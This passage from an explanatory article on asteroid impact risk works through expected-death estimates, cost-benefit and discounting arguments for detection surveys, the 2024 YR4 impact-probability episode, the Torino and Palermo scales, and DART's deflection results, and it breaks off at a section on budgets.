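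| Tobacco | 5,000,000 |

The Council warns in a note under its table that the entries are of different kinds. The figures for shark attacks, earthquakes, traffic accidents and HIV/AIDS are projected from past deaths. Those for malaria and tobacco are also based on actual deaths, but depend on judgments about their cause. The asteroid figure comes from models of impacts and tsunamis, an assumption that impacts above the threshold cause ecological collapse, and a statistical estimate of how many objects exist.

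Morrison thought the average number of deaths a year meant little to most people. Before the survey, each person's annual chance of dying in an impact was around one in a million, but impacts did not actually kill one person in a million every year. He argued that society needs to know when and where the next impact will happen, and that a survey can determine this by checking the asteroids one at a time.

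Nugent and colleagues also objected to averaging because it can hide rare impacts with global effects behind the far more common local ones. They compared the chance of an impact with the chance of other events and left death tolls out of the headline result. They estimated about a 1 in 155 chance that an object larger than 140 metres will hit Earth during an average lifetime of 71 years, and found this to be higher than an individual's chance of being struck by lightning. This avoids the uncertainty in the fatality curve, but it compares an event anywhere on the planet with something that happens to one person, so it does not give an individual's chance of being killed by an asteroid.

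### What observation supports

People often cite asteroids as a risk known from frequencies, which is largely fair for the rate of impacts. Researchers estimate that rate from surveys of the number of objects and from orbital calculations of their chance of hitting Earth, and check it against fireballs and craters. Blast estimates also draw on observations of nuclear tests, craters and the flattened forest at Tunguska.

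No such record exists for a global catastrophe. Morrison described impacts on that scale as "literally unprecedented in human history", and researchers have to rely on evidence from volcanic eruptions, nuclear tests, ancient impacts and other substitutes. In NASA's figures for the time before any survey, these unobserved global effects account for about four fifths of expected deaths.

The geological record sets some limits on how deadly large impacts could be. An asteroid about 5 km across hits Earth roughly every 30 million years. Mass extinctions are less frequent, so Boslough concluded that an impact of this size probably does not cause one every time. This does not establish that most people would survive, since a species can survive a disaster that kills nearly all its members. Fossils cannot show how many people would starve after a failed harvest, or how well governments would share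 the remaining food. The outcome may also depend on where the asteroid lands. An impact that sets off large fires could darken the sky worldwide, while the same asteroid falling into a deep ocean basin might have little effect on the climate.

How people respond is also hard to model. Evacuation could save many of those near the impact site, but the National Research Council warned that governments could misinterpret a small impact and even go to war over it. A fatality curve based only on the size of the object leaves out both possibilities.

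### What later models changed

Since 2010, researchers have replaced the single radius of destruction with simulations of many possible asteroids. *Ensemble Risk Assessment in Support of the 2016 NEO Science Definition Team* (Mathias, Wheeler and colleagues, 2017) describes the model used for NASA's 2017 study. The model draws the asteroid's properties and path at random, simulates how it breaks up in the atmosphere, and calculates where the blast pressure would reach 4 pounds per square inch or the heat would cause third-degree burns. It then counts the people in that area, using a map with cells half as wide as those used in 2003. A version limited to objects below 300 metres simulated millions of impacts. An object of about 200 metres might hit a remote place and affect nobody, but there is a small probability that it would affect a million people.

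Stokes and colleagues used the new model to estimate the residual risk for 2023 at about 180 casualties a year. Tsunamis made up 53 percent of the residual risk in the 2003 study but only around 1 percent in the new estimate. Regional damage on land contributed about 5 percent, and global climate effects 95 percent. The risk from smaller impacts had therefore dropped from about 200 casualties a year to around 10. Better damage models must account for most of that drop, because surveys had found far too few small asteroids to explain it.

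Expected deaths from global effects rose from 88 a year in the 2003 projection to about 170, even though astronomers had found more of the large asteroids than the earlier team expected. World population grew far too little to explain this near doubling, so most of the increase probably comes from different assumptions about what a large impact would do. Boslough found that the newer assessments broadly agree on around 100 deaths a year. This agreement is weak evidence about the largest impacts, because nobody can check the climate part of any of these models against an observed case.

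The new breakdown also changes where the benefit of a search for 140-metre asteroids would come from. Stokes and colleagues estimated that a survey that removed 90 percent of the risk from objects smaller than 1 km would reduce the total from 180 casualties a year to fewer than 80. If smaller impacts account for only about 10 of the 180, nearly all of that reduction must come from the large asteroids that the survey would also find.

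## How the result changes with the lives that are counted

The National Research Council's 2010 estimate of 91 expected deaths a year covers the whole world. If a government values preventing each death at $10 million, preventing all 91 would be worth $910 million a year. About one person in 24 lives in the United States, so on average about four of the 91 would die there. A government that counted only those four would put the benefit at about $40 million a year.

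The choice of whose lives to count can decide whether a survey is worth its cost. Open Philanthropy (2013), a US grant-making organization, cited the Council's estimate that finding 90 percent of the 140-metre objects by 2030 would take about $50 million a year. This is a small fraction of the benefit worldwide, but it exceeds the benefit to Americans even if the survey prevented every death. A search costs the same however many countries it protects. If every government counted only its own residents, each might find the search too expensive, even though together they would gain far more than it cost.

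The result also depends on how many years are counted. In 2012 Alan Harris, whose estimates the Council had used, treated surveys as insurance. According to an account that Open Philanthropy quotes, he estimated that spending about $1 billion over 16 years would reduce expected deaths from 64 to 33 a year, or about $2 million per death avoided during those 16 years. Harris thought this was expensive as insurance and that the real value of surveys was scientific. If avoiding a death is worth $10 million, the surveys are cheap, unless only American deaths are counted, which raises the cost to about $48 million per death avoided.

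Harris counts only 16 years of benefit from the surveys, although astronomers can often rule out an impact for a century. Over a hundred years, at the lower death toll, the same $1 billion comes to about $320,000 per death avoided worldwide and $7.7 million per American death avoided, which is below the $10 million.

### A decision model for two telescopes

In *Evaluating Investments in Asteroid Detection Technologies to Prevent Catastrophic Impacts on Earth*, Palley, Jose and colleagues calculated how high the value of a life would have to be for a search to be worth its cost. They considered the Vera Rubin Observatory in Chile, which they expected to cost $700 million to build and operate, and NEO Surveyor, at another $800 million.

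Their model is a decision tree with more than 200 branches, according to the Darden School of Business, where one of the team teaches. Each branch is a possible course of events with its own probability. The analyst compares the expected harm across all the branches with and without a telescope. *A Multiattribute Decision Model to Evaluate Potential Investments in Near-Earth Object Detection* (2023) presents an earlier version. A multiattribute model scores an outcome on several measures, such as deaths, property damage and environmental harm, and its users decide how much of one they would trade for another.

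The team found that Rubin was worth its cost if a life is valued at more than $1.18 million, and that adding NEO Surveyor was worthwhile above about $3 million. The value assigned to a life affected the result more than any other input. Published values range from $45,000 to $18.3 million, and the US road safety agency uses about $14.2 million, so both telescopes are worth their cost by most standards. They probably would not be if only American lives were counted, because the two thresholds would rise to about $28 million and $72 million. This assumes that the model's deaths are spread across countries in proportion to population and that lives make up most of the benefit.

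The costs have also changed. Behind the Black's *NASA approves $1.2 billion asteroid-hunting space telescope* reported that NASA has committed $1.2 billion to NEO Surveyor. That would raise the $3 million threshold to about $4.5 million. Counting the whole cost of Rubin, which opened in 2025, as spending on asteroid detection overstates the cost of the search, because Rubin also does much other astronomy.

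Palley and colleagues found that asteroids of 140 metres or less pose a greater combined threat than those of 500 metres or more, because astronomers have located nearly all the large ones and almost none of the estimated 150,000 small ones. This conflicts with the 2017 NASA study, in which global climate effects made up 95 percent of the remaining risk. The telescopes look worthwhile either way. If lives were the only benefit, the thresholds would imply that Rubin prevents about 600 deaths and NEO Surveyor about 270 more. The survey in the 2017 study cut expected casualties by about 100 a year, so it would match that total in nine years.

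All these figures treat a certain loss of 100 lives a year as equal to a yearly 1-in-10-million chance of losing a billion. A risk-averse government would pay more to avoid the small chance of losing a billion. Palley and colleagues draw on research into risk aversion and ambiguity, which is uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. They posted their model online so that analysts who disagree with an input can change it and see whether the answer changes.

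Risk aversion also makes the value of asteroid defense depend on unrelated dangers. The American Economic Association describes a case in which society first removes the threat of climate change. With less background risk, people become somewhat less willing to pay for further protection, so an asteroid project loses value even though the asteroids and the technology are the same. The research the association summarizes therefore recommends considering all possible catastrophes together when deciding which to prevent.

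### Posner's reverse calculation

Richard Posner, a US appeals judge and law professor, started from what governments already spend. In *Catastrophe* (2004) he divided annual spending on a risk by the loss if the disaster happened:

> implied annual probability = annual spending ÷ loss if the event happens

At this probability, the spending equals the expected annual loss. Posner concludes that spending should rise if scientists think the event is much more likely. *The Big One*, Parson's (2007) review of the book, gives the inputs for two asteroid cases, each with spending of about $4 million a year.

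| | 10 km asteroid | 2 km asteroid |
|---|---|---|
| Lives counted | 12 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Value per life | $50,000 | $2 million |
| Loss | $600 trillion | $3 quadrillion |
| Implied annual probability | 1 in 150 million | 1 in 750 million |
| Posner's or Parson's estimate of the actual probability | 1 in 50 to 100 million | 1 in 250,000 |

The 12 billion in the first case is twice the population at the time, to allow for future lives. Spending looks about right for the larger asteroid and far too low for the smaller one.

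The first of these results depends on Posner's decision to cut the value of a life a hundredfold for risks below one in a million. He argued that people tend to ignore such small risks, and that studies of what people pay for safety do not cover them. Parson found neither reason persuasive. Even at a constant $5 million per life, a person would pay only a few dollars to remove such a small risk, so the lack of data does not support a lower value. People also tend to overestimate small risks that they dread or cannot control. At $5 million per life, the implied probability falls to 1 in 15 billion, and spending looks far too low for the larger asteroid as well.

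The impact frequency is the weak number in the second case. By the asteroid count in NASA's 2003 study, objects above 2 km hit Earth about once in 3.4 million years, nearly 14 times less often than Posner assumed. Insurance Journal (2017) used his figures to calculate an expected loss of $12 billion a year. The longer interval reduces that to about $900 million, still more than 200 times the spending.

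An analyst can also hold the frequency fixed and solve for the value of a life. Posner's 2 km case implies 6,000 expected deaths a year, so $4 million in spending is about $670 per expected death, or $9,000 with the longer interval between impacts. Both figures are below the lowest published value of a life that the Darden School gives.

Such a gap suggests that spending is too low, but it does not establish how much more to spend, because the calculation leaves out what the money achieves. If nothing could deflect an asteroid or protect people from it, the right amount would be zero however large the expected loss. If a cheap telescope removed the whole risk, the right amount would be the price of the telescope. Parson makes the point with a simple model. Suppose that spending E reduces the probability of a loss L according to P = k × E^(−a), where k is a constant and a measures how strongly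 the risk responds to money. Spending and expected loss together are smallest when

> E = a × P × L

Posner's rule gives this answer only if a equals 1, meaning that doubling the spending halves the risk. If a is 0.1, doubling the spending lowers the risk by only 7 percent, and the best budget is a tenth of the expected loss. Parson accepted the rule for rough comparisons between numbers that are far apart. Parson also considered asteroids Posner's most convincing case, because scientists can estimate how often asteroids hit Earth.

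The implied probability also does not show what anyone believed, because a legislature may spend $4 million without considering any probability. The method still faces the problem of pricing an unprecedented disaster. Healy (2004), in *Invading the Moon*, pointed out that Posner concedes that pricing extremely unlikely disasters is essentially arbitrary when there is little evidence of how likely they are.

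### Counting people who have not been born

Posner's doubling makes only a modest allowance for future lives. Matheny (2007) argued in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* that preventing extinction has the value of all future human lives, so preventing even a very unlikely extinction could be worth a great deal. As an example, he estimated the cost-effectiveness of a hypothetical programme to detect and, if necessary, deflect all near-Earth asteroids over a century.

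Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, updated the estimate for the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford. He looked at the surveys that astronomers had already carried out, at a cost of about $600 million, and used this formula:

> cost per life saved = cost ÷ (chance of impact × lives lost × chance that early detection prevents the loss)

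| | Catastrophe without extinction | Extinction, humanity confined to Earth | Extinction, humanity confined to the Solar System |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of asteroid | 1–10 km | 10 km or more | 10 km or more |
| Chance of impact in a century | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 1.5 million | 1 in 1.5 million |
| Expected lives lost in an impact | 1.9 billion | 10¹² | 10²⁵ |
| Chance that detection prevents the loss | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |
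| Result | $31,600 per life | $18,000 per life | About 500 million lives per dollar |

The 1.9 billion figure is a quarter of a world population of 7.5 billion. For the extinction cases, Newberry assumed that an impact has a 1 percent chance of ending humanity, and so counted 1 percent of either 10¹⁴ or 10²⁷ future lives. The smaller total is 10 billion people per century for a million years. The 1 in 20 figure is a placeholder, because nobody has ever averted an impact.

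Newberry called the first column a robust lower bound on cost-effectiveness. He called the extinction figures a tentative upper bound because scientists disagree about whether even a very large impact would end humanity. He compared the results with the roughly $9 million that governments commonly pay to prevent one death and the roughly $3,500 that the best charities spend to save a life. At $31,600 per life saved, asteroid surveys are good value for a government but cost about nine times as much as those charities. They compete with the charities only if future lives count and humanity's future is much larger than 10¹⁴ lives.

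Newberry's estimates for further searching are less consistent. He assumed that another $1.2 billion could find the remaining asteroids, and used the estimate in Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) that the remaining chance of an asteroid above 1 km hitting Earth is 1 in 120,000 per century. This gives about 16,000 expected deaths and a cost of $75,000 per life. But he treated all of those deaths as preventable. Applying the 1-in-20 chance he used for past surveys raises the cost to about $1.5 million per life.

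Newberry's extinction estimate for the same search, just under $1,800 per life, changes even more. He multiplies a remaining chance of 1 in 150 million by all 10¹⁴ future lives. He describes that chance as the probability of extinction, but if it is the probability of a 10 km impact, like his earlier 1 in 1.5 million, then the 1 percent chance of extinction applies here too. Restoring both factors raises the cost to about $3.6 million per life. That still passes a government's usual test, but it is about a thousand times what the best charities need to save a life.

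### Discounting

Newberry gives a life a million years from now the same weight as a life today. Economists usually discount later benefits, in part because money invested now grows. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a benefit 100 years away counts for about 1/19 of its value, and a benefit 500 years away counts for less than 1/2,000,000.

Discounting future lives at 3 percent a year removes nearly all of their value. If 10¹⁴ people live over a million years, or 100 million a year, together they count as about 3.3 billion lives today. Newberry's $18,000 per life then rises to more than $150 million, even counting people already alive. Discounting also matters over a century, when equal annual benefits count as about 32 years' worth. This raises the cost of Harris's surveys per American death avoided from $7.7 million to about $24 million, again well above the $10 million value.

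Posner discounted at 3 percent when he assessed particle accelerators and climate change. According to Parson, he also sketched other ways to weigh present against future consequences but never used them. The 6 billion future lives he allowed for are much closer to the discounted total than to Newberry's.

Whether to discount lives is an ethical question, separate from the return on money. Alexandrie and Eden, in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost Effective?*, cite work for and against giving future welfare full weight. They call the reasoning Matheny used the "long-run argument" and note that other researchers have applied it to climate change and pandemics. They conclude that standard population models do not make preventing extinction uniquely cost-effective.

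### When tiny probabilities dominate

A large enough future can outweigh any small probability. In *Defending the Only Home That We Have Ever Known*, Boslough objects that if humanity has infinite value, even a minute chance of losing it would seem to justify infinite spending, including spending that wrecks the economy. Newberry's inputs are finite but have a similar effect. Assuming that humanity is limited to the Solar System rather than to Earth multiplies the benefit by ten trillion, far more than any plausible revision of the impact frequency could offset.

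The economist William Nordhaus raised a related objection to a theorem by Martin Weitzman, which assumes that society would pay without limit to avoid even a minute chance of the end of civilization. Bailey's *How much should we pay to avoid the tiny risk* reports that Nordhaus showed the world would then spend $10 trillion to avoid a one-in-100-billion chance of an asteroid impact. Nordhaus argued that people do not behave like this, and Bailey gives as an example the roughly $4 million a year that humanity spends on asteroids. Posner took the same $4 million as a sign of neglect, and the spending figure alone is not enough to determine which of them is right.

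Some absurd results come from errors in the multiplication. RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020) reports a calculation that values all present and future lives at $50,000 each, or $150 quintillion in total, and justifies spending up to $750 trillion a year on asteroid defense. This is more than nine times the world economy, and the article rightly calls it preposterous. The two totals imply one extinction every 200,000 years, but a 10 km asteroid hits Earth only about once every 100 million years. At that frequency, the limit falls to $1.5 trillion a year, and Newberry's 1 percent chance of extinction from such an impact reduces it to $15 billion.

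Another reply is that preventing one extinction does not secure the whole future, because other dangers remain. *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, an online essay, argues that lowering near-term risk may barely raise the chance of the most valuable distant futures. If humanity faces a 1 percent risk of extinction from all causes in every century, it can expect to last about 100 more centuries, or 10¹² lives at 10 billion per century. This is a hundredth of Newberry's smaller total, so his cost per life rises from $18,000 to $1.8 million. The reply fails if humanity eventually becomes much safer, because preventing extinction now would then preserve a far longer future.

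Some people believe that bringing someone into existence cannot be a benefit, a view described by Beckstead, Singer and Wage. On this view, extinction harms only those alive now and those who will exist anyway. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, a forum essay, estimates the loss to people alive now at 247 billion years of life, from 7.6 billion people with an average of 32.5 years left. If an impact every 100 million years caused that loss, the average loss would be about 2,500 years of life per year. At $100,000 per year of life, preventing it would have been worth about $250 million a year before the asteroid surveys. With the remaining chance of 1 in 150 million per century, it is worth less than $2 million a year.

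Matheny's case for asteroid defense included future generations, but he wrote that even if humanity were going to die out within a generation, ordinary values of a statistical life would justify spending $16 billion to $32 billion a year. That range would fit the 1990s estimate of 3,000 expected deaths a year if each life is valued at roughly $5 million to $11 million. At the same values, the 91 deaths a year in the 2010 report would justify about $0.5 billion to $1 billion a year.

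## Deciding whether to deflect a particular asteroid

Expected annual deaths are an average over asteroids that nobody has found. Once astronomers discover one, they estimate the probability that it will hit Earth on a particular date. That probability depends on how precisely they know the asteroid's orbit, and further observations move it towards 0 or 1, nearly always towards 0.

### Calculating the chance of an impact

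Astronomers calculate the chance of an impact from the range of orbits that fit their measurements, as they did for Apophis in 2004. Small differences in the time each orbit takes add up, so by the next close approach the asteroid's possible positions lie along a line that can be hundreds of thousands of kilometres long. The impact probability is the share of those positions that lead to a collision, weighted by how well each orbit fits the data.

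The asteroid 2024 YR4, about 60 metres across, provides numbers simple enough to work through. By the spring of 2025, astronomers had ruled out a collision with Earth in December 2032 but not one with the Moon. According to de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026), in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, the best estimate of its place on the line was −269,000 km, with a standard error of 23,000 km. Positions between −260,500 and −257,870 km led to an impact on the Moon. That strip starts 0.37 standard errors from the best estimate and ends 0.48 away. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance of a lunar impact is

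> Φ(0.48) − Φ(0.37) ≈ 0.042

where Φ(z) is the share of the distribution below z. The published figure was 4.3 percent.

The strip is 2,630 km wide, so at that level of precision the probability could not have exceeded about 4.6 percent, even if the best estimate had been at the centre of the Moon. A low probability at this stage partly reflects how little astronomers know. The next table keeps the same best estimate and shows how the probability changes as the standard error shrinks.

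| Standard error | Chance of hitting the Moon |
|---|---|
| 23,000 km | 4.2% |
| 10,000 km | 6.5% |
| 5,000 km | 3.2% |
| 2,000 km | 0.001% |

The first improvement in the estimate of the asteroid's orbit mostly eliminates positions far from the Moon, so the Moon takes up a larger share of the remaining range. Later improvements leave the Moon outside that range. An impact probability therefore often rises before it falls sharply. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) describes this pattern as well understood.

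Large rises in an asteroid's estimated impact probability, such as 2024 YR4's rise from 0.05 percent to 3.1 percent, are rare. If today's estimate is sound, the average of the values it might take later, weighted by their likelihood, must equal today's value. An asteroid that starts at 0.05 percent therefore has at most a 1 in 62 chance of ever reaching 3.1 percent, because a higher chance would push the average above 0.05 percent.

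### From 0.05 to 3.1 percent and back

The ATLAS survey's telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4 on December 27, 2024, two days after the asteroid had passed Earth at about twice the Moon's distance, so it was already moving away and growing fainter. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), a review for NASA, traces the response. The table adds figures from *Potential impactor 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2025), a presentation by an orbit specialist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and from reports published at the time by The Washington Times (2025), NASA and Astronomy (*Asteroid 2024 YR4's odds of hitting Earth in 2032*).

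| Date | Chance of hitting Earth on December 22, 2032 |
|---|---|
| December 27, 2024 | about 0.05% |
| January 21, 2025 | about 0.5% |
| January 27 | 1% |
| February 7 | 2.3% |
| February 18 | 3.1% |
| February 19 | 1.5% |
| February 20 | 0.28% |
| February 24 | 0.004% |

Two centres in Europe ran the same calculation independently, and ESA's figure peaked at 2.8 percent. The centres had compared methods in January and agreed that small differences were acceptable, but that they should all announce at the same time that the probability had passed 1 percent.

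Moonlight stopped observations of asteroid 2024 YR4 for about a week in February. By then the asteroid was so faint that only large telescopes could follow it, according to *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026). Observations from some of the largest ground-based telescopes, including the Very Large Telescope in Chile, then ended the alert within days.

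On February 4, Farnocchia presented simulations of how the impact probability might change before the asteroid faded from view in April. It would probably fall below 0.1 percent, but in the worst case it would exceed 20 percent. There was also a real possibility that the asteroid would fade from view while the probability was still significant, and telescopes on the ground would not see it again until 2028.

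The chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Moon was 1.7 percent in late February 2025, according to NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025), and rose to 4.3 percent after the James Webb Space Telescope observed the asteroid that May. An impact could have thrown debris towards satellites and any people working on the Moon. Astronomers then found two brief periods when Webb could observe the asteroid again, on February 18 and 26, 2026. It was about as faint as anything they had tried to track, and three teams measured its position separately.

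The new measurements cut the standard error from 23,000 to 720 km and put the best estimate at −280,610 km, about 28 standard errors from the nearest position that would hit the Moon. De Wit and colleagues expect the asteroid to pass 22,900 km from the Moon's centre, give or take 800 km. They also ruled out any impact on Earth in the next hundred years. The asteroid appeared half a standard error from its predicted place in the sky, so the earlier 4.3 percent was a reasonable estimate from less precise data.

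The alert over Apophis in 2004 lasted only a few days. Borzych puts the peak chance of an impact in 2029 at 2.7 percent. Astronomers found the asteroid in images that the Spacewatch survey had taken three months before its discovery, and they used the longer record of its positions to rule out the 2029 impact. Radar observations in 2021 ruled out an impact for at least a century.

Astronomers can also search old images for the asteroid and rule out any possible orbit that would have put it in an image where it doesn't appear. They have to be sure that it would have been bright enough to show up. ESA said in January 2025 that no such search for 2024 YR4 had yet met the agreed criteria.

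### The Torino and Palermo scales

The Torino Scale, which is meant for the public, combines the probability of an impact with the damage it would do into a whole number from 0 (no significant hazard) to 10 (a certain collision with global consequences). 2024 YR4 reached level 3, which requires at least a 1 percent chance of an impact capable of local destruction. Apophis reached level 4 because it could have devastated a region. New asteroids reach level 1 two or three times a year.

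The Torino scale uses whole numbers, which makes it easy to explain but can make small disagreements look larger than they are. The three centres' first impact probabilities for 2024 YR4 were within 20 percent of one another, yet the European centres rated it 1 and NASA's rated it 0.

Specialists use the Palermo Scale, which Steven Chesley and colleagues published in 2002. It compares an asteroid's risk with the background frequency, the average rate at which objects of at least the same energy hit Earth:

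> Palermo value = log₁₀ [p ÷ (f × t)], with f = 0.03 × E^(−0.8)

Here p is the impact probability, t is the number of years until the possible impact, f is the background frequency per year, and E is the energy in megatons. A value of 0 means the asteroid is as great a threat as all the unknown objects of its size or larger over the same period. A value of −2 means it is a hundredth as great, and +1 means it is ten times as great.

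*Astronomy* gave the energy of 2024 YR4 as 7.7 megatons. At the peak, with 7.8 years to go, the calculation was

> log₁₀ [0.031 ÷ (0.0059 × 7.8)] ≈ −0.17

or about two thirds of the background risk. For Apophis, a probability of 2.7 percent, an interval of 24 years and an energy of 2,000 megatons give about +1.2, or 16 times the background.

The background frequency in this formula looks out of date. It implies an impact of at least 7.7 megatons every 170 years, whereas Farnocchia put the average interval for objects the size of 2024 YR4 at about 5,000 years. With the longer interval, the asteroid's risk peaked at about 20 times the background, which would have given it a Palermo value of +1.3. The scale still ranks asteroids of similar size sensibly, but for small ones a value of zero corresponds to a risk well above the background that current surveys imply.

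Farnocchia also used the 5,000-year interval to estimate how often such alerts should occur. If one in a hundred asteroids that reach a 1 percent impact probability hits Earth, there should be about a hundred alerts for every impact, or one alert every 50 years. This assumes that telescopes detect the asteroids in advance. They have missed most small ones so far, but Borzych expects the Vera Rubin Observatory and NEO Surveyor together to find about ten times as many near-Earth objects as surveys do now. False alarms should therefore become more common, although the danger will not have changed.

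### What a 1 percent chance sets in motion

Two international groups have agreed when to act. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) links observatories and orbit specialists, and NASA coordinates it. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, which ESA chairs, brings together space agencies that might have to deflect an asteroid. They recommend three steps:

| Step | Chance of impact | Size | Time until impact |
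|---|---|---|---|
| IAWN issues a warning | above 1% | above 10 m | no limit |
| Space agencies start planning missions | above 1% | above 50 m | within 50 years |
| Governments start preparing on the ground | above 10% | above 20 m | within 20 years |

The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) issued its first formal asteroid warning on January 29, 2025, two days after the estimated probability that 2024 YR4 would hit Earth passed 1 percent. Astronomers then estimated its size at 40 to 90 metres, so they could not tell whether it met the 50-metre threshold for mission planning. On February 24, IAWN informed the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group and the United Nations in its *Final Notification* (2025) that the probability had fallen to 0.004 percent. The Webb telescope measured the asteroid at 60 metres, plus or minus 7, only after the threat to Earth had gone.

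The thresholds start communication and planning but don't commit any government to launching anything. The asteroid's impact probability approached 1 percent just as a new US administration took office, and according to Borzych, NASA staff had to explain the notification procedures to officials who had never seen them.

### What DART showed

NASA spent about $325 million on DART, the spacecraft that hit Dimorphos on September 26, 2022. Dimorphos, which is about 150 metres across, orbits a larger asteroid, Didymos, so astronomers could measure the effect of the impact from the ground by timing its orbits. Nugent and colleagues report that the impact changed Dimorphos's speed by 2.6 millimetres per second and its orbital period, which had been almost 12 hours, by 33 minutes.

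The DART spacecraft weighed about 580 kg and hit the asteroid Dimorphos at 6.1 km per second. Its momentum alone would have changed the asteroid's speed by only about 0.8 millimetres per second. Most of the push came from rock that the collision threw backwards, which pushed the asteroid the way exhaust pushes a rocket.

A change of this size is useful only with a long lead time. If an asteroid on a roughly circular path around the Sun gains or loses a little speed, its orbit takes slightly more or less time, and the difference grows with every lap:

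> shift along the orbit ≈ 3 × change in speed × time

A push that changed the speed of a 150-metre asteroid by 2.6 millimetres per second would take about 26 years to shift it by one Earth radius. A 60-metre asteroid has about a sixteenth of the mass, so the same push would change its speed by about 41 millimetres per second and shift it by 15,000 km, more than two Earth radii, in four years. However, the collision might break up the smaller asteroid instead of moving it in one piece, because its escape velocity is only about 35 millimetres per second.

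DART showed that a spacecraft can find and hit a small asteroid, and that the impact can push the asteroid harder than the spacecraft's momentum alone would. It did not establish how hard a different asteroid would recoil, since that depends on strength, density and shape. The National Research Council noted in 2010 that these properties vary so much that visiting enough asteroids to catalogue them would be too expensive. NASA also chose DART's target years in advance and had no deadline to meet. In October 2024, ESA launched a follow-up mission, Hera, to measure the mass of Dimorphos and examine the damage. It is planned to arrive in late 2026. China has announced its own deflection test.

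### Acting before an impact is certain

How long governments can wait for better data depends on the method. The National Research Council thought that evacuation and other civil defense might be the only choice with less than a year or two of warning. Slow methods, which push or pull an asteroid gently, need decades and work only on objects up to about 100 metres across. Kinetic impactors need less time than slow methods but more than civil defense.

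The Council wrote about attacking objects "predicted with near certainty" to hit Earth and cause significant damage. It also recognised that deflection may have to begin before an impact is certain, and a simulation in its report used an impact probability of 0.5 as the trigger. The asteroid 2024 YR4 could have forced a decision before anyone could be certain of an impact. *2024 YR4* (2026), a paper on searching for the asteroid in images from 2016, points out that new observations in 2028 would have come too late to prepare a deflection mission for 2032.

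When the probability of impact is low, a good reason not to strike an asteroid is that a push moves every possible orbit, including those that would have missed. Suppose the asteroid's possible positions lie along a line, Earth takes up 15,000 km of that line, the best estimate is a direct hit, and the standard error is 150,000 km. The chance of impact is about 4 percent, and it is still about 4 percent after a push of 15,000 km, because orbits that would have narrowly missed on one side now hit. If the standard error is small enough to make the chance of impact 50 percent, the same push lowers it to about 23 percent, and a push twice as large lowers it to 2 percent.

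This argument applies to hitting the asteroid, and governments can start building a spacecraft much earlier. In an example with invented figures, a 60-metre asteroid might hit Earth in ten years. A mission would cost $1 billion, including a scout to measure the orbit and a spare impactor, and would prevent an impact 80 percent of the time. An impact would cost $50 billion, mainly in property, because people would have left. Astronomers would know whether the asteroid was on course for Earth before the spacecraft reached it, and operators would let the spacecraft fly past if the asteroid was going to miss.

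A government can pay the full $1 billion now, or it can spend $100 million on design, wait until observations show whether the asteroid will hit Earth, and pay the other $900 million only if it will.

| Chance of impact | Expected loss without a mission | Average loss prevented | Net gain from paying in full now | Net gain from starting with design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.5 billion | $0.4 billion | −$0.6 billion | $0.3 billion |
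| 10% | $5 billion | $4 billion | $3 billion | $3.8 billion |
| 50% | $25 billion | $20 billion | $19 billion | $19.5 billion |

The break-even probability, above which a precaution is worth its cost, is 2.5 percent for the full commitment:

> $1 billion ÷ (0.8 × $50 billion) = 0.025

Starting with design lowers the threshold to about 0.26 percent. If the probability of impact is 1 percent, a government should therefore pay to keep the mission possible, but not buy the whole mission. On these figures, waiting for a probability of 50 percent before spending anything would be a poor rule, even if 50 percent were a sensible threshold for predicting the collision itself.

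The cheaper option depends on getting decisive observations in time. If the asteroid will be out of sight until it is too late to build the spacecraft, the government has to decide using the 2.5 percent figure. Webb's observations of 2024 YR4 in 2026 shortened that gap by two years, but ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* says most people had assumed the asteroid would stay out of sight until 2028.

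The result also depends on where the asteroid might land. Its possible impact points lie along a corridor, which for 2024 YR4 ran from the eastern Pacific across northern South America, the Atlantic and Africa to South Asia, according to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Near Earth Asteroids*. If an impact would cause $10 billion of damage, the break-even probability for the full commitment rises to 12.5 percent. If it would destroy a large city and cost $500 billion, the break-even probability falls to 0.25 percent. A push that is too weak could also move the impact point along the corridor from one country to another, and comparing total costs does not settle whether anyone is entitled to take that risk.

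Building a spacecraft before anyone finds a target would remove some of the delay. If an object of 50 metres or more hits once every 2,600 years on average, the chance of such an impact during the spacecraft's 20 years in storage is about 0.8 percent. With the same invented loss and success rate, having the spacecraft ready is worth at most about $310 million, slightly less than DART cost. The real value is lower, because a stored spacecraft helps only if the warning is too short to build one but long enough to deflect the asteroid. Larger asteroids would do more damage, but they hit less often and surveys are more likely to find them decades ahead.

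Research and test flights are easier to justify than a spacecraft kept in storage because their results can be used against any asteroid and they can reveal a failure while there is still time to correct it. In 2010 the National Research Council judged that work on deflection was too immature to choose a best method, and it recommended starting with a research programme.

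## The 2010 National Research Council report and the money that followed

Congress asked the National Research Council's committee to find the "optimal approach" to completing the search for 140-metre objects and to developing a way to deflect one. The council replied that no definition of "optimal" would satisfy everyone, because there are too many variables and reasonable people could weigh them differently. For the search, the choice was mainly between speed and cost. A space telescope working with one on the ground might finish as early as 2022. A large ground-based telescope would cost less and finish before 2030, but only if other branches of astronomy paid for most of its construction.

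The committee also had to obtain independent cost estimates. A contractor priced eight projects, and its figures differed widely from those of the teams proposing them, according to an appendix to the National Research Council report. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory expected a half-metre infrared space telescope to cost $600 million to $650 million, while the contractor estimated $550 million to $1.8 billion. The contractor's estimate for the telescope now called the Vera Rubin Observatory was lower than the project team's. The committee thought most of the designs were too immature to price and did not use the estimates in reaching its conclusions.

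### Three budgets

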